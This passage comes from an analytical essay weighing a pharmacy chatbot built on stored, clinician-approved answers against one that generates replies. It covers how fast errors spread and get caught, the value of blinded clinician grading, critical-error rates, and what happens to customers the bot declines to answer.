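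A wrong stored answer to the most common question misleads about 290 people a day. In ten days it misleads about 2,900, as many as a generator with a 2% error rate would mislead on that question in 17 months. Correcting the stored text stops the error for everyone, while the generator may keep making mistakes for as long as the pharmacy uses it. So whether the answer bank misleads fewer people depends heavily on how quickly someone finds the error.

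Errors in common stored answers should come to light sooner than the generator's errors. If one in 1,000 misled customers complains, the first complaint about a wrong stored answer to the most common question arrives after three or four days on average. For the 500th most common question, it takes nearly five years, so only a scheduled review is likely to find the mistake. With the generator, the first complaint about the most common question takes nearly six months, and it may look like a one-off.

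Fresh generation can also repeat the same error, however. When researchers asked six chatbots about postal votes in Pennsylvania, all six gave the same outdated rule. A model that has learned something false can repeat it to every customer in slightly different words. The error then spreads as widely as one in a stored answer, but the pharmacy has no stored text to correct.

### What could change the choice

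Approved answers make most sense for questions that are common, are dangerous to get wrong, and have a settled answer. A pharmacist can make sure that a stored answer always includes the ulcer warning, which matters because omissions caused most of the severe errors reported in *First, do NOHARM*. Users don't always want more freedom, either. In *A Chatbot to Meet Parents' Information Needs*, parents liked the menu of a scripted chatbot that explains a newborn's screening result, and some wouldn't have known what to ask without one.

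Better evidence about the generator could overturn this. The pharmacy could collect real questions about medicines and the conversations around them, then have clinicians grade the approved and generated replies without knowing which is which. If approved answers about medicines fail 0.3% of the time, as in the example, about 1,000 generated replies without a harmful error would suggest that the model is at least as safe. The clinicians would have to count omissions and false hits as well as false statements, or the test would favour one route.

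The argument for generation is that stored answers can't cover everything, because people ask questions nobody planned for and describe their problems in ways that a script misreads, as both Woebot and the bank found. In *Development, Feasibility, Acceptability, and Usability of an Artificial Intelligence–Powered Chatbot (Suzy)*, people recovering from addiction had trouble setting goals and arranging appointments with a rule-based chatbot, and adding a language model made both easier. Leaving someone without an answer can do harm too, which is why *First, do NOHARM* also scores the option of doing nothing.

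The most useful measurement for this argument would be the critical-error rate, which is missing from the bank's trial. If 0.2% of the scripted bot's conversations contained a critical error, against 0.7% of the generative bot's, then the generative bot, which made far fewer mistakes overall, would have made serious ones more than three times as often. The bank's reviewers already had definitions of a critical error and could have applied them to both bots.

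The pharmacy also needs to know what happens to customers it refuses to answer. It could ask a random sample of them, with their consent, what they did next. Refusing is probably safe if most rang a pharmacist, but if many guessed the dose, even a generator that is wrong 2% of the time might have served them better.
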